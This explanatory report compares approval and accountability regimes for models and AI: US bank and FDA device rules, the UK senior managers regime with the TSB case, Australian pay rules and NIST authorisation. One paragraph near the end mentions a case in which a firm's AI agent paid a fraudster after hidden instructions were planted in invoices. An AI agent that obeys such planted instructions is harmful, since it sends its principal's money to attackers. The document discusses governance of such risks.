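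The change on early use is more substantial. In 2011 the regulators mainly had in mind models that a bank could not yet test properly, though they also let risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions with deadlines and limits on use. In the 2026 text, SR 26-2, they accept business urgency as a reason to use a model before validating it. Urgency is a much easier reason to find than a shortage of data, and the managers who feel it are often the ones who want the model. An office in the position of JPMorgan's in January 2012 could have argued that its need was urgent. The regulators do ask for suitable controls in such cases, such as limits on use or closer monitoring, but they no longer specifically tell the bank to document that it skipped the validation.

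The agencies have also dropped the minimum of one review a year. They now write that the timing and frequency of validation vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. This makes sense for a stable model of minor importance. For Marlow's default model, the bank would have to choose an interval itself, and the committee should write it into the approval.

### Who has to follow the guidance

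The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business. In 2011, regulators told all banks to make their policies consistent with the guidance issued that year, although they accepted that a small bank could do much less.

SR 26-2 does not set enforceable standards, even for large banks. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they note in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could not criticise Marlow just because its inventory left out the validator's name. She could act if nobody at the bank knew which models it was using and the confusion put the bank at risk, but much of the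 damage might already have happened by then.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

British regulators put more emphasis on naming a responsible person. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out five principles for managing model risk in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The PRA expects banks covered by the statement to give overall responsibility for their model risk framework to a named senior manager, who has personal duties under British rules. That manager answers for the framework as a whole and need not have approved any particular model, which in Bovens's terms is accountability from the top.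 If Marlow were British, its chief risk officer might answer for the framework even if he had missed the committee's meeting on 3 March.

### AI systems that the guidance leaves out

Another footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text and images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. Other kinds of AI remain covered. The agencies excluded these two because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they advise banks to rely on their own risk management and governance to decide what controls such systems need.

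The guidance could cover only one of the models used in a single loan decision. It covers Marlow's default model. If the bank also uses a language model to read applicants' accounts and extract the figures that the default model needs, the guidance does not cover the language model. A validator who followed the guidance would still have to check the quality of those figures, but she would have no federal guidance on how to validate the language model, and the bank might never add it to its inventory.

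The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, and particularly on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Meanwhile, by June, banking regulators were raising AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use.

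On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess the systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI following an executive order. It suggests judging risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can initiate payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By contrast, SR 26-2 excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model.

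The framework also covers several parts of an approval record. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deployment and again after a material change, a bank may document what a system should and should not do, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The board and senior managers may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory, and give someone the authority to approve a system at important stages of its life. The framework is more specific about ownership than the April guidance on ordinary models.

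The word "may" matters, though, because the framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations of banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Marlow gave an AI agent the power to approve loans without naming an owner, an examiner could ask why, but could not cite the framework as a rule that the bank had broken. The OCC also left out a name when it disclosed, in a footnote, that it had used AI to help prepare the framework and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human".

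## How medical device makers sign off designs and software changes

Medical device makers have less freedom than banks over whether to record who approved something. At several points in a device's design, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects whoever approves the work to sign and date the approval. If a maker breaks the FDA's quality rules, its device is legally "adulterated", and the agency can act against both the device and any person responsible.

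These rules form Part 820 of the FDA's regulations. Since 2 February 2026, Part 820 has mainly required device makers to follow ISO 13485, the international standard for their quality systems. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the final rule that made the change, explains that many companies were already complying with two nearly identical sets of requirements. According to eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's online text of Part 820, the design requirements apply to devices in the FDA's two higher-risk classes and to a few low-risk ones, including any automated with software. They therefore cover most AI that diagnoses patients.

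### One diagnostic device, from inputs to production

Suppose a company called Penrose is developing Lumen, software that analyzes photographs of the retina and reports to a clinic whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist.

Penrose starts with the design inputs, the requirements Lumen must meet. Lumen must flag at least 87 per cent of patients who have the eye disease and clear at least 85 per cent of those who don't. It must work with one model of desktop camera, and nurses must be able to use it. ISO 13485 requires the company to review and approve these inputs, and FDA interprets "approved" in the standard to mean signed and dated. Amira Shah, Penrose's head of clinical affairs, signs them on 3 March.

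By then the engineers have trained dozens of experimental models. The FDA does not expect a company to record every change it considers in the very early stages, but once Shah has approved the inputs, Penrose has to document changes to the design.

The engineers produce the design outputs, which are the trained model, the code around it, the instructions for nurses and the criteria for accepting a finished copy. Someone must approve these outputs, again with a signature and date, before Penrose releases them for the next stage. The company also holds design reviews at major decision points. The record of each review must identify the design, the date and the participants, but it need not include a signed approval.

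Verification checks the outputs against the inputs. The engineers run Lumen on 1,000 stored photographs. It flags 276 of the 300 patients with the disease (92 per cent) and clears 630 of the 700 without it (90 per cent), so it meets both targets.

For a device, unlike in banking, validation means checking whether the product meets its users' needs in realistic conditions. Penrose has nurses try Lumen in four clinics, and a fifth of their photographs are too dark to use because the rooms are bright. Verification could not have revealed this, since the stored photographs were all good. The engineers add a message that asks the nurse to dim the lights and try again. This is a design change, so Penrose must review it, test it as appropriate and have someone approve it before implementing it.

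Transfer to production comes last. A scanner manufacturer would check that its factory can build the approved design. Penrose checks that the package it will install for customers contains the approved model. It can do this by comparing fingerprints, as investigators did at Calder. ISO 13485 then requires a record of who authorised the product's release.

Penrose keeps records of each design step and its approvals in a design and development file. The current specifications and production instructions go in a medical device file, and the release goes in a batch record. An investigator would look in the design file to find out why Penrose had accepted Lumen's error rate, and would start with the batch record to find out which version a clinic had received.

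### What changed in February 2026

The older Part 820, reproduced in FDA (2011), set out most of its requirements for signatures step by step. The table compares the older rule with ISO 13485 as the FDA now applies it.

| Step or record | Old Part 820 | Since 2 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design inputs and outputs | Approver's signature and the date | "Approved", which the FDA reads as signed and dated |
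| Design review | Reviewers' names and the date; at least one reviewer without direct responsibility for the stage | Participants' names and the date; no explicit demand for an independent reviewer |
| Verification and validation | Method, date and names of those who did the work | Planned methods, results and conclusions; no explicit demand for names |
| Design changes | Approval before the change takes effect; signatures on changed documents | Approval before the change takes effect, signed and dated |
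| Release of a finished device | Dated signature of a designated person | Identity of the person who authorised release; an approved batch record |
| Main files | Design history file, device master record, device history record | Design and development file, medical device file, batch record |
| Reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews | Exempt from FDA inspection | Open to FDA inspection |

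The FDA's 2022 draft proposed a broader duty, requiring the signature of each person who approved or re-approved a record. Companies complained that this seemed to cover every record they kept, and the agency dropped the requirement. Part 820's section on records no longer mentions approval signatures, so the duty to sign now depends on how the FDA interprets one word in ISO 13485.

The loss of the independent reviewer could matter more. FDA writes that ISO 13485 gives companies "adequate flexibility" while still recognising the value of independent review, and the standard requires specialists at a review alongside people from the functions concerned. But a small company could now choose only reviewers who had worked on the stage under review, and the record would look complete. Banking regulators moved in a similar direction two months later with SR 26-2.

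FDA investigators can now read a company's internal audits, including any that found missing approvals. Several commenters warned that audit reports would become less complete or less useful if the FDA could see them. The agency replied that other regulators already had access to such reports, and that its own investigators had long been able to see the complaints and defects behind them. Neither side offered evidence about how candid the reports were.

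### What an electronic signature has to show

Shah will probably sign on a screen. Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, set out in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), lists the conditions under which the agency treats an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. Other rules, such as Part 820, determine which records need signing.

A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature (the rule's examples are review, approval, responsibility and authorship). Suppose the engineer signs Lumen's test report as its author, a statistician signs as its reviewer, and Shah signs to approve it. A reader can then tell that only Shah accepted the result. Without the meanings, each of them could later say that someone else had made the decision.

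The company must verify a person's identity before issuing them a signature, which nobody else may ever use. Signing requires at least two components, typically a user code and a password, unless the system uses biometrics such as fingerprints. The software must link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily copy it to another record. It must also keep a time-stamped audit trail of every entry, change and deletion, without hiding the record's earlier contents. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some parts of the rule, including the audit trail requirement, but it kept enforcing the provisions on signatures.

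Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures, "in order to deter record and signature falsification". The aim is to stop people from forging or disowning signatures, and the rule doesn't require any check that the signer understood the document or even opened it. It also makes quick signing easier, because a person who signs several times in one continuous session has to enter both components only for the first signature and can use one of them for the rest. Shah could approve thirty documents in five minutes and comply with Part 11, although anyone checking whether signatories examine what they sign could tell from the time stamps that she hadn't.

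### Approving a model's changes in advance

Changes to software deserve at least as much attention as the original design. In its 2002 guidance *General Principles of Software Validation*, the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242 recalls (79 per cent), the maker had introduced the defect by changing the software after the product was in use.

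A maker ordinarily has to notify the FDA again and wait for clearance before it sells a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI because a company may want to retrain a model several times a year. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA approve a limited set of future changes in advance. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the company lists in its plan the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

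When Penrose submits Lumen to the FDA, it includes a plan for retraining the model. Under the plan, Penrose may use new photographs from the same desktop camera, for the same kinds of patients. Each new version must go through a fixed test that includes 400 patients with the disease. It must detect the disease in at least as many of them as the old version did and clear at least as many healthy patients. Its detection rate must not fall by more than two percentage points in any age group. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device.

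A year later, the engineers retrain Lumen. The current version detects 368 of the 400 patients (92 per cent). The new one detects 376 (94 per cent) and does no worse among healthy patients. Among the 50 patients over 75, detection falls from 46 to 45 (from 92 to 90 per cent), which is within the limit. Shah reviews the results and signs the approval, Penrose files it with the design records, and the new version goes to clinics with whatever notice the plan requires. The FDA does not examine this version before its release.

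If the new version had missed one more patient over 75, detection in that group would have dropped to 88 per cent, and the plan would have barred Penrose from releasing it, however well it did overall. With only 50 patients in the group, each one changes the detection rate by two percentage points, so the test can hardly distinguish a real decline from chance. Shah can only apply the limit she has, and any request for more elderly patients should have come when Penrose wrote the plan and the FDA reviewed it.

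The engineers then retrain Lumen to work with a cheaper handheld camera, and this version detects 96 per cent of patients. Despite the better score, it falls outside the plan, which covers only the desktop camera. A different camera produces different images and could significantly affect how well Lumen works, so Penrose needs two approvals. Shah, or whoever else Penrose has designated, must approve the design change, and the FDA must clear the modified device before Penrose sells it. Penrose could have asked to include handheld cameras in the original plan if it had been able to specify how it would test them.

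Under a plan, therefore, the FDA makes its decision earlier and the company decides on each version. The approval record for a retrained model should identify the plan it relies on, the part of the plan that permits the change and the result of every test the plan requires. An inspector could not tell from a signature alone whether Shah had the authority to approve the model.

### Who can stop a release in Europe

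European Union law attaches named people to both devices and medicines, but it gives them different powers.

Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer must have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. If Penrose sold Lumen in Europe, this person would have to ensure that the company properly checked the device's compliance with the rules before releasing it. She would also be responsible for keeping the technical documentation up to date, monitoring the device once it was in use and reporting serious incidents. The regulation does not require her to sign each release, and it gives her no explicit power to block one. She could refuse to confirm that the checks took place, but whether that stopped the release would depend on the authority Penrose's own procedures gave her.

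The Qualified Person, a role in the EU's 2001 directive on medicines, has a much stronger position. A licensed manufacturer must always have one available. For every batch, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. The manufacturer must keep the register for at least five years, and inspectors can ask to see it. If the Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch, the company cannot lawfully sell it. Managers could ask another Qualified Person, but that person would have to certify the batch under their own name.

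The compliance person has more explicit protection than the Qualified Person. Under the regulation, she must suffer no disadvantage within the organisation for properly carrying out her duties, whether or not she is an employee. The medicines directive has no equivalent provision. It requires the manufacturer to enable the Qualified Person to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities, but otherwise the Qualified Person is protected mostly by the company's need for the certificate. The directive deals more with disciplining Qualified Persons, whom national authorities may suspend once proceedings for neglect of duty have begun. People in both roles can also use the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive, which covers reports about public health and product safety.

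Neither arrangement is obviously enough when an employer wants to launch. A company could ignore its compliance person without ever punishing her. It cannot ignore a Qualified Person, so an impatient manager has more reason to pressure one. An AI developer that wanted a similar safeguard would need to combine the two by blocking any release without a particular person's certificate and forbidding retaliation if that person withheld it.

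### What inspectors find

FDA investigators can easily spot a missing approval, but their instructions limit what they can conclude when an approval is present. Under the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), they should not record observations about the "adequacy, safety, or efficacy of a particular design", only about whether the company's design procedures are adequate and whether it followed them. If Shah had approved a poor design after following every step, the investigator could not list the design itself as a fault. The FDA's reviewers consider safety separately, when a company seeks permission to sell a device.

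The same instructions tell investigators to check that companies assess how each change affects their permission to sell the device. In March 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes. The agency said Dexcom had changed a component of its sensors and sold them without the required new clearance, and that the changed sensors were less accurate than the originals. Some patients rely on these readings to decide how much insulin to take. Dexcom's staff may have approved the change, but the law also required clearance from the FDA.

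An older case shows that a completed risk assessment can still be wrong. In April 2017 the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude Medical, a maker of implanted heart defibrillators. St. Jude had commissioned an outside assessment of its products' cybersecurity in 2014. The assessment found several risks that the company had not adequately controlled, and identified the devices' built-in universal unlock code as a hazard that attackers could exploit. The FDA found that St. Jude had not accurately carried these findings into its own risk assessments, which therefore rated the remaining risks as acceptable. Anyone who approved those documents without reading the outside report was accepting greater risks than the documents showed. Investigators discovered the error because they could compare the two sets of records.

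We can't tell from these letters how often such failures happen. They contain the FDA's allegations, and the agency chooses many of its inspections because a device is risky or a company has had problems before. The public rarely hears about companies that keep excellent records or companies whose empty approvals nobody has noticed.

### Whether the signatures make devices safer

The case for controlling device design is reasonably good. Congress gave the FDA authority over it in 1990, after an FDA study attributed to faulty design about 44 per cent of the quality problems that led to voluntary recalls over six years. But the controls that followed in 1996 included planning, testing, risk analysis and review as well as signatures, and they applied to nearly all higher-risk devices at once. Most low-risk devices are exempt, but they are too different to serve as a comparison. Even if recalls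 for design faults had then fallen, nobody could have told how much of the drop was due to the signatures.

In its 2024 rule, FDA describes the old requirements as effective but offers no measurement. It estimates that the new ones will save about $532 million a year in compliance costs, but does not count any injuries prevented. The committee behind ISO 13485 warns in its practical guide (ISO, 2017) that a quality system on its own "will not necessarily lead to" better products.

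The rule's most direct evidence for human checks concerns labels. The FDA kept a requirement for companies to inspect them because, in its experience, automatic readers had missed errors that later led to recalls. A company that uses such readers must therefore have a designated person examine at least a sample of the labels they have passed. The missed errors are evidence for having someone look at the labels, but the FDA has no comparable evidence on what the signature adds.

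## Named executives and officials who answer for a decision

A signature on a design record identifies who approved the design, but the signer may be fairly junior, and the executives above her may never have heard of it. British financial regulators instead make each bank decide in advance which executive answers for each part of its business. If something goes badly wrong in that part, they can fine that executive even if someone else made the decision.

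These rules form the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to British banks since March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

### The accountability firewall

In 2012, after staff at several banks had rigged the benchmark interest rate LIBOR, Parliament set up a commission on banking standards. Its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, described an "accountability firewall" between senior bankers and the misconduct below them. Executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they had not seen, so they had little reason to look. If they plainly had known, they could use Thompson's problem of many hands as an excuse, saying that everyone had agreed to the decision and no individual was to blame. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects all turn out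 to be guilty.

The commission wanted senior managers to have to prove that they had done their jobs properly. Parliament legislated for this in 2013 but abandoned it in 2016, so the regulator now has to prove that they failed to. Parliament kept a new crime that the commission had also proposed. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years if she knew of the danger and her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect.

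### How a bank puts a name to each area

Suppose Marlow, the bank with the credit model, is British and wants Priya Nair to run its technology. Before she starts, the bank assesses whether she is honest, competent and financially sound, and asks the regulators to approve her. The PRA shares this work with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The law gives them three months to decide. The latest quarterly figures the FCA cited in April 2026 show that it met that deadline for 99.7 per cent of applications and that the PRA met it for all.

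Marlow also submits a statement of responsibilities, which lists what Nair will answer for, such as the bank's computer systems and its contracts with software suppliers. The regulators prescribe some responsibilities that each must go to a senior manager, and the bank allocates the rest. A management responsibilities map covers the whole firm, including who reports to whom. If nobody's statement includes the suppliers, someone reading the map should notice the gap before a supplier fails.

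If Marlow breaks a rule in Nair's area, the regulators can act against Nair personally, but they have to show that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. A separate conduct rule requires her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the bank complies with regulation. The bank's breach alone does not prove that she did anything wrong. The regulators consider what she knew or ought to have known, whether she chose suitable people to delegate to and supervised them, and how she responded to warnings.

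The "certification" part of the regime covers less senior staff who could still do serious harm. The bank itself checks and certifies them every year.

### TSB's move to a new computer system

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to rent its computer system from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own software, which Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. TSB hired Carlos Abarca as chief information officer and made him responsible for the move and for overseeing SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what followed in detail.

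TSB planned to switch in November 2017 but fell behind, and Abarca played an important part in the decision to postpone. A few services, including the mobile app and cash machines, moved early and had problems. In October 2017, senior executives, including Abarca, reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, the chief risk officer warned the board in a report that TSB still could not tell how much risk it faced from SABIS's services, including those provided by SABIS's own suppliers. SABIS had 85 suppliers and considered four of them critical.

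The last steps took less than three weeks in April 2018:

- On 4 April SABIS asked its critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready.
- On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that three of the four had done so. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern.
- On 10 April the last supplier's confirmation arrived. The board met that day to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds system.
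- On 17 April SABIS completed the remaining tests. Abarca signed an attestation for the board with one paragraph on SABIS, which ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."
- On 18 April the board considered a memorandum of 972 pages that recommended going ahead.
- Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April TSB moved its customers to the new system.

The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

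In 2022 the two regulators fined the bank more than £48 million. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca as well. It took 15 per cent of his income from TSB in the tax year before the move, and then gave him a 30 per cent discount for settling:

$$0.15 \times £777{,}357 \approx £116{,}600 \qquad\quad 0.70 \times £116{,}600 = £81{,}620$$

Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the case as the first for breach of the senior managers' conduct rule.

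The PRA fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier, SABIS, properly. It did not fine him for the decision to go ahead, which the board had delegated to a sub-committee. He had not made sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS after the trouble with the early services, or obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. He had relied on its letter without investigating further, though the PRA described the letter as, to some extent, a statement of "good intention or expectations" about work still to be done. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

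### The records behind "reasonable steps"

The PRA could reach these conclusions because TSB had kept a lot of paper. Each record helped it to establish something different.

| Record | What the PRA could establish from it |
|---|---|
| Statement of responsibilities | Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the move |
| Responsibilities map | Executives remained accountable for their part of the move even if they delegated the work |
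| Risk register | Abarca owned the risk that the move would make services unstable |
| Reports from October 2017 | The early services had gone badly, and TSB knew too little about SABIS's suppliers |
| SABIS's letter and the suppliers' confirmations | Tests were unfinished, and all but one of the confirmations had caveats |
| Abarca's attestation | He vouched for the letter without describing any check of it |
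| Board papers | Directors received his paragraph but not the letter |

The statement, the map and the risk register established that overseeing SABIS was Abarca's job, but they could not show how well he did it. To judge that, the PRA had to compare the warnings he had received with the assurance he accepted. SABIS finished its tests the day before the board's decision, so Abarca could have asked for an updated letter based on actual results, but he didn't.

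Better records might also have helped Abarca. The PRA accepts that TSB kept talking to SABIS and its critical suppliers until the move. If he had asked hard questions in those talks, a dated note of the questions and answers would have been good evidence of reasonable steps. A regime like this gives executives a selfish reason to record their doubts and what they did about them, but it also gives nervous executives a reason to produce records that only look diligent.

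Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's findings. It is also uncertain whether closer supervision would have prevented the failure. The immediate causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA concluded only that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government proposed to make the regime cheaper to follow. The government, the PRA and the FCA aim to halve the regulatory burden, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to its consultation. The Treasury argues that ten years of experience show that several legal requirements do not improve governance or conduct. It supports this mainly with the views of the 58 people and organisations that replied, many of which have to follow the rules.

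The larger reforms would require Parliament to change the law. The regulators could then let firms fill some senior posts without prior approval. Firms would assess the candidates themselves and notify the regulator, and these managers would have the same duties and liabilities as those approved in advance. A few respondents feared that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their group's headquarters. The PRA did not criticise TSB's choice of Abarca, but prior approval gives a regulator a chance to ask how an executive will challenge a company he used to run.

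The government also plans to repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators set their own. Firms complained that they had to update statements for temporary delegations and interim cover, and some suggested recording minor changes internally instead. This would save work, but minor changes can matter to an investigator. If Nair were on leave when Marlow launched an AI system, her statement would still name her, and only the bank's internal record could show who had stood in.

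The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) contains changes that the regulators could make without new legislation, including some to statements and maps. Most took effect on 24 April 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the bill with the larger reforms had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July. The firm expected it to become law by the end of the year.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

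The regulators have not prescribed a senior manager's responsibility for AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so each firm has to decide who is responsible. At Marlow, responsibility for the language model that reads applicants' accounts could fall to Nair, who runs the technology, to the head of lending, whose staff use the model, or to the chief risk officer, who oversees models. Each might assume that one of the others was responsible.

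The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the authorities were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that could cause harm. In July the Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned, also recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies as AI becomes more autonomous (summarised in CMS's *The Mills Review*).

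The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that they cover governance and accountability, among other subjects. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

In November the FCA said more clearly that firms using AI agents, and their senior managers, remain responsible for complying with the rules whether they build a system or buy it (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, including under stress.

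The TSB case suggests what this could mean in practice. Most banks will buy their most capable models from a developer and receive a system card with them. If Nair told Marlow's board that she was satisfied with the system card, she would be doing roughly what Abarca did with SABIS's letter. She would be in a much stronger position if her staff had tested the model on the bank's own documents, and if she had asked the developer about any results that worried them.

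### Australia puts pay at risk

Australia adopted a similar system, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which applied to its four largest banks from July 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. Each bank had to give the regulator an accountability statement for every senior executive and an accountability map of the whole firm. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and extended to insurers and the trustees of pension funds in March 2025. Only firms above certain size thresholds now have to file the statements and maps.

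Unlike British regulators, Australian regulators register executives without first judging whether they are suitable, and leave that judgment to the firm. If two executives share a responsibility, both are accountable for all of it, which makes it harder for either to blame the other.

The Australian law also ties accountability to pay. A firm must hold back at least 40 per cent of an executive's variable pay, such as bonuses, for at least four years, unless the amount held back would be under A$50,000. If the executive fails in her duties, the firm must reduce her variable pay in proportion to the failure. Suppose she earns a bonus of A$600,000, so the firm holds back at least A$240,000. If it discovers two years later that she ignored warnings about a system she answered for, it must decide how serious the failure was and cut her pay accordingly, possibly by the whole amount held back.

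Separate pay rules also require British banks to defer bonuses. Because the firm still holds the money, it can withhold a bonus without going to court. But the firm is judging its own executive, and the colleagues who decide may have wanted the launch as much as she did. The government dropped an earlier plan to fine individual executives for breaching their accountability duties, though regulators can disqualify them from senior roles.

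### The official who accepts the risk

Under the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency may not operate an information system until a senior official, called the authorising official, has accepted the risk in writing.

Suppose an agency wants to use Tern, software that ranks disability claims by how likely they are to qualify. Tern's system owner, the manager responsible for buying and running it, first works out how much damage a breach or breakdown could do. Her team chooses and installs suitable security and privacy controls, and an assessor checks whether they work. She then sends the authorising official a package that mainly contains the security and privacy plans, the assessor's report, and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

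The authorising official can either sign an authorisation to operate or refuse it. By signing, he explicitly accepts, on the agency's behalf, the remaining risk to the agency, individuals and others. The decision document gives any conditions and either an expiry date or a schedule for reviewing the risk. He may let a representative do most of the preparation, but NIST doesn't allow him to delegate the decision or the signature. The official must also be a government employee, so a contractor cannot accept the risk for the public.

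NIST also covers what happens when the official who approved a system leaves. His successor reviews the documents and, if she is willing to accept the same risk, signs a new decision. Otherwise, she can require changes or stop the system. At many companies, a new executive inherits her predecessor's approvals without having to read them. Signing a new decision at least gives a successor a clear occasion to read them, and she can't later say that the risk was someone else's.

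The authorisation mainly concerns security and privacy. Tern could be secure and still rank deserving claimants near the bottom. An investigator who found a signed authorisation could conclude that someone had accepted the risk of a data breach, but not the risk of unfair rankings.

### High-impact AI and waivers

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which deals with that second kind of risk. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. Tern would almost certainly qualify. The memo excludes national security systems.

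Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, its data quality, its possible effects on people, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, which must also document that the agency has accepted the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies a year to apply these practices to high-impact AI they already used, or stop using it.

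An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its context, then determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency keeps a central list of its waivers, reports them to the budget office and publishes a summary.

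If a flood produced thousands of urgent claims before Tern's managers had finished testing, the chief AI officer might waive the test so that the agency could use Tern immediately. The waiver would record a named official's reason, which later readers could compare with what happened. Without a waiver procedure, the managers might quietly use Tern anyway and leave no explanation for the missing test. But if nobody questioned the official's reason, "critical operations" could cover almost any deadline, just as a bank's "urgent business need" could.

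Pilots can also be exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency therefore needs to record when a pilot ends. Otherwise, staff could rely for years on a system that had never been fully assessed.

### Deciding, owning an area and accepting risk

People use "accountable" for at least three roles. A decision-maker approves or rejects a particular release. An accountable executive runs an area and answers for how it works, whether or not she made the decision. The person who accepts the residual risk states that the organisation can tolerate what may still go wrong.

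One person can have more than one of these roles. NIST's authorising official both decides and accepts the risk, while the system owner runs the system. TSB divided the roles differently. The board's sub-committee had authority to approve the move, and Abarca ran the area. The risk register listed him as the owner of the risk of disruption, but owning a risk means managing it, not judging whether the bank can tolerate it. In its notice, the PRA describes TSB, rather than any individual, as accepting the risks of the move.

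Confusing the roles can lead investigators to question the wrong person. At Calder, the company whose AI agent paid a fraudster, Ines Okafor approved the launch and accepted the risk of hidden instructions in invoices. Suppose the head of engineering ran the area that included the payment settings. An investigator should ask Okafor why she overruled the tester, and whether the authority the chief executive had delegated to her covered a risk of that size. The investigator should ask the head of engineering how one of his staff could raise the payment limit tenfold without approval. He took no part in the launch and is not named in the approval record, but under a regime like Britain's, the regulator would probably examine his conduct more closely than Okafor's. It would need to know what he had done before 13 May to stop people changing settings on their own.

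## Experiments on whether having to justify a decision changes it

Rules that require a signature or name a responsible executive are based on the assumption that people decide more carefully when they will have to answer for the decision. Psychologists have tested that assumption in laboratories since at least the early 1980s. Later researchers studied doctors and police officers who were newly required to write down their reasons. The results are mixed, partly because people who expect to be questioned can respond in several ways, only some of which improve the decision.

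### A model of an approver's choice

A simple model with invented numbers shows how accountability can either correct a decision or spoil it. Suppose an approver gains $b$ from saying yes to a release, perhaps through a bonus or her boss's goodwill. She loses $c$ if the release does harm and someone traces the decision to her. Call the probability of harm $p$ and the probability that someone traces it $q$. If she thinks only of herself, she approves when

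$$b > p \times q \times c$$

Let $p$ be 2 per cent, $b$ 100 and $c$ 20,000. If the company keeps poor records and $q$ is only 10 per cent, her expected personal cost is 0.02 × 0.10 × 20,000 = 40, which is less than $b$, so she approves. If good records raise $q$ to 90 per cent, her expected cost is 360, which is more than $b$, so she refuses.

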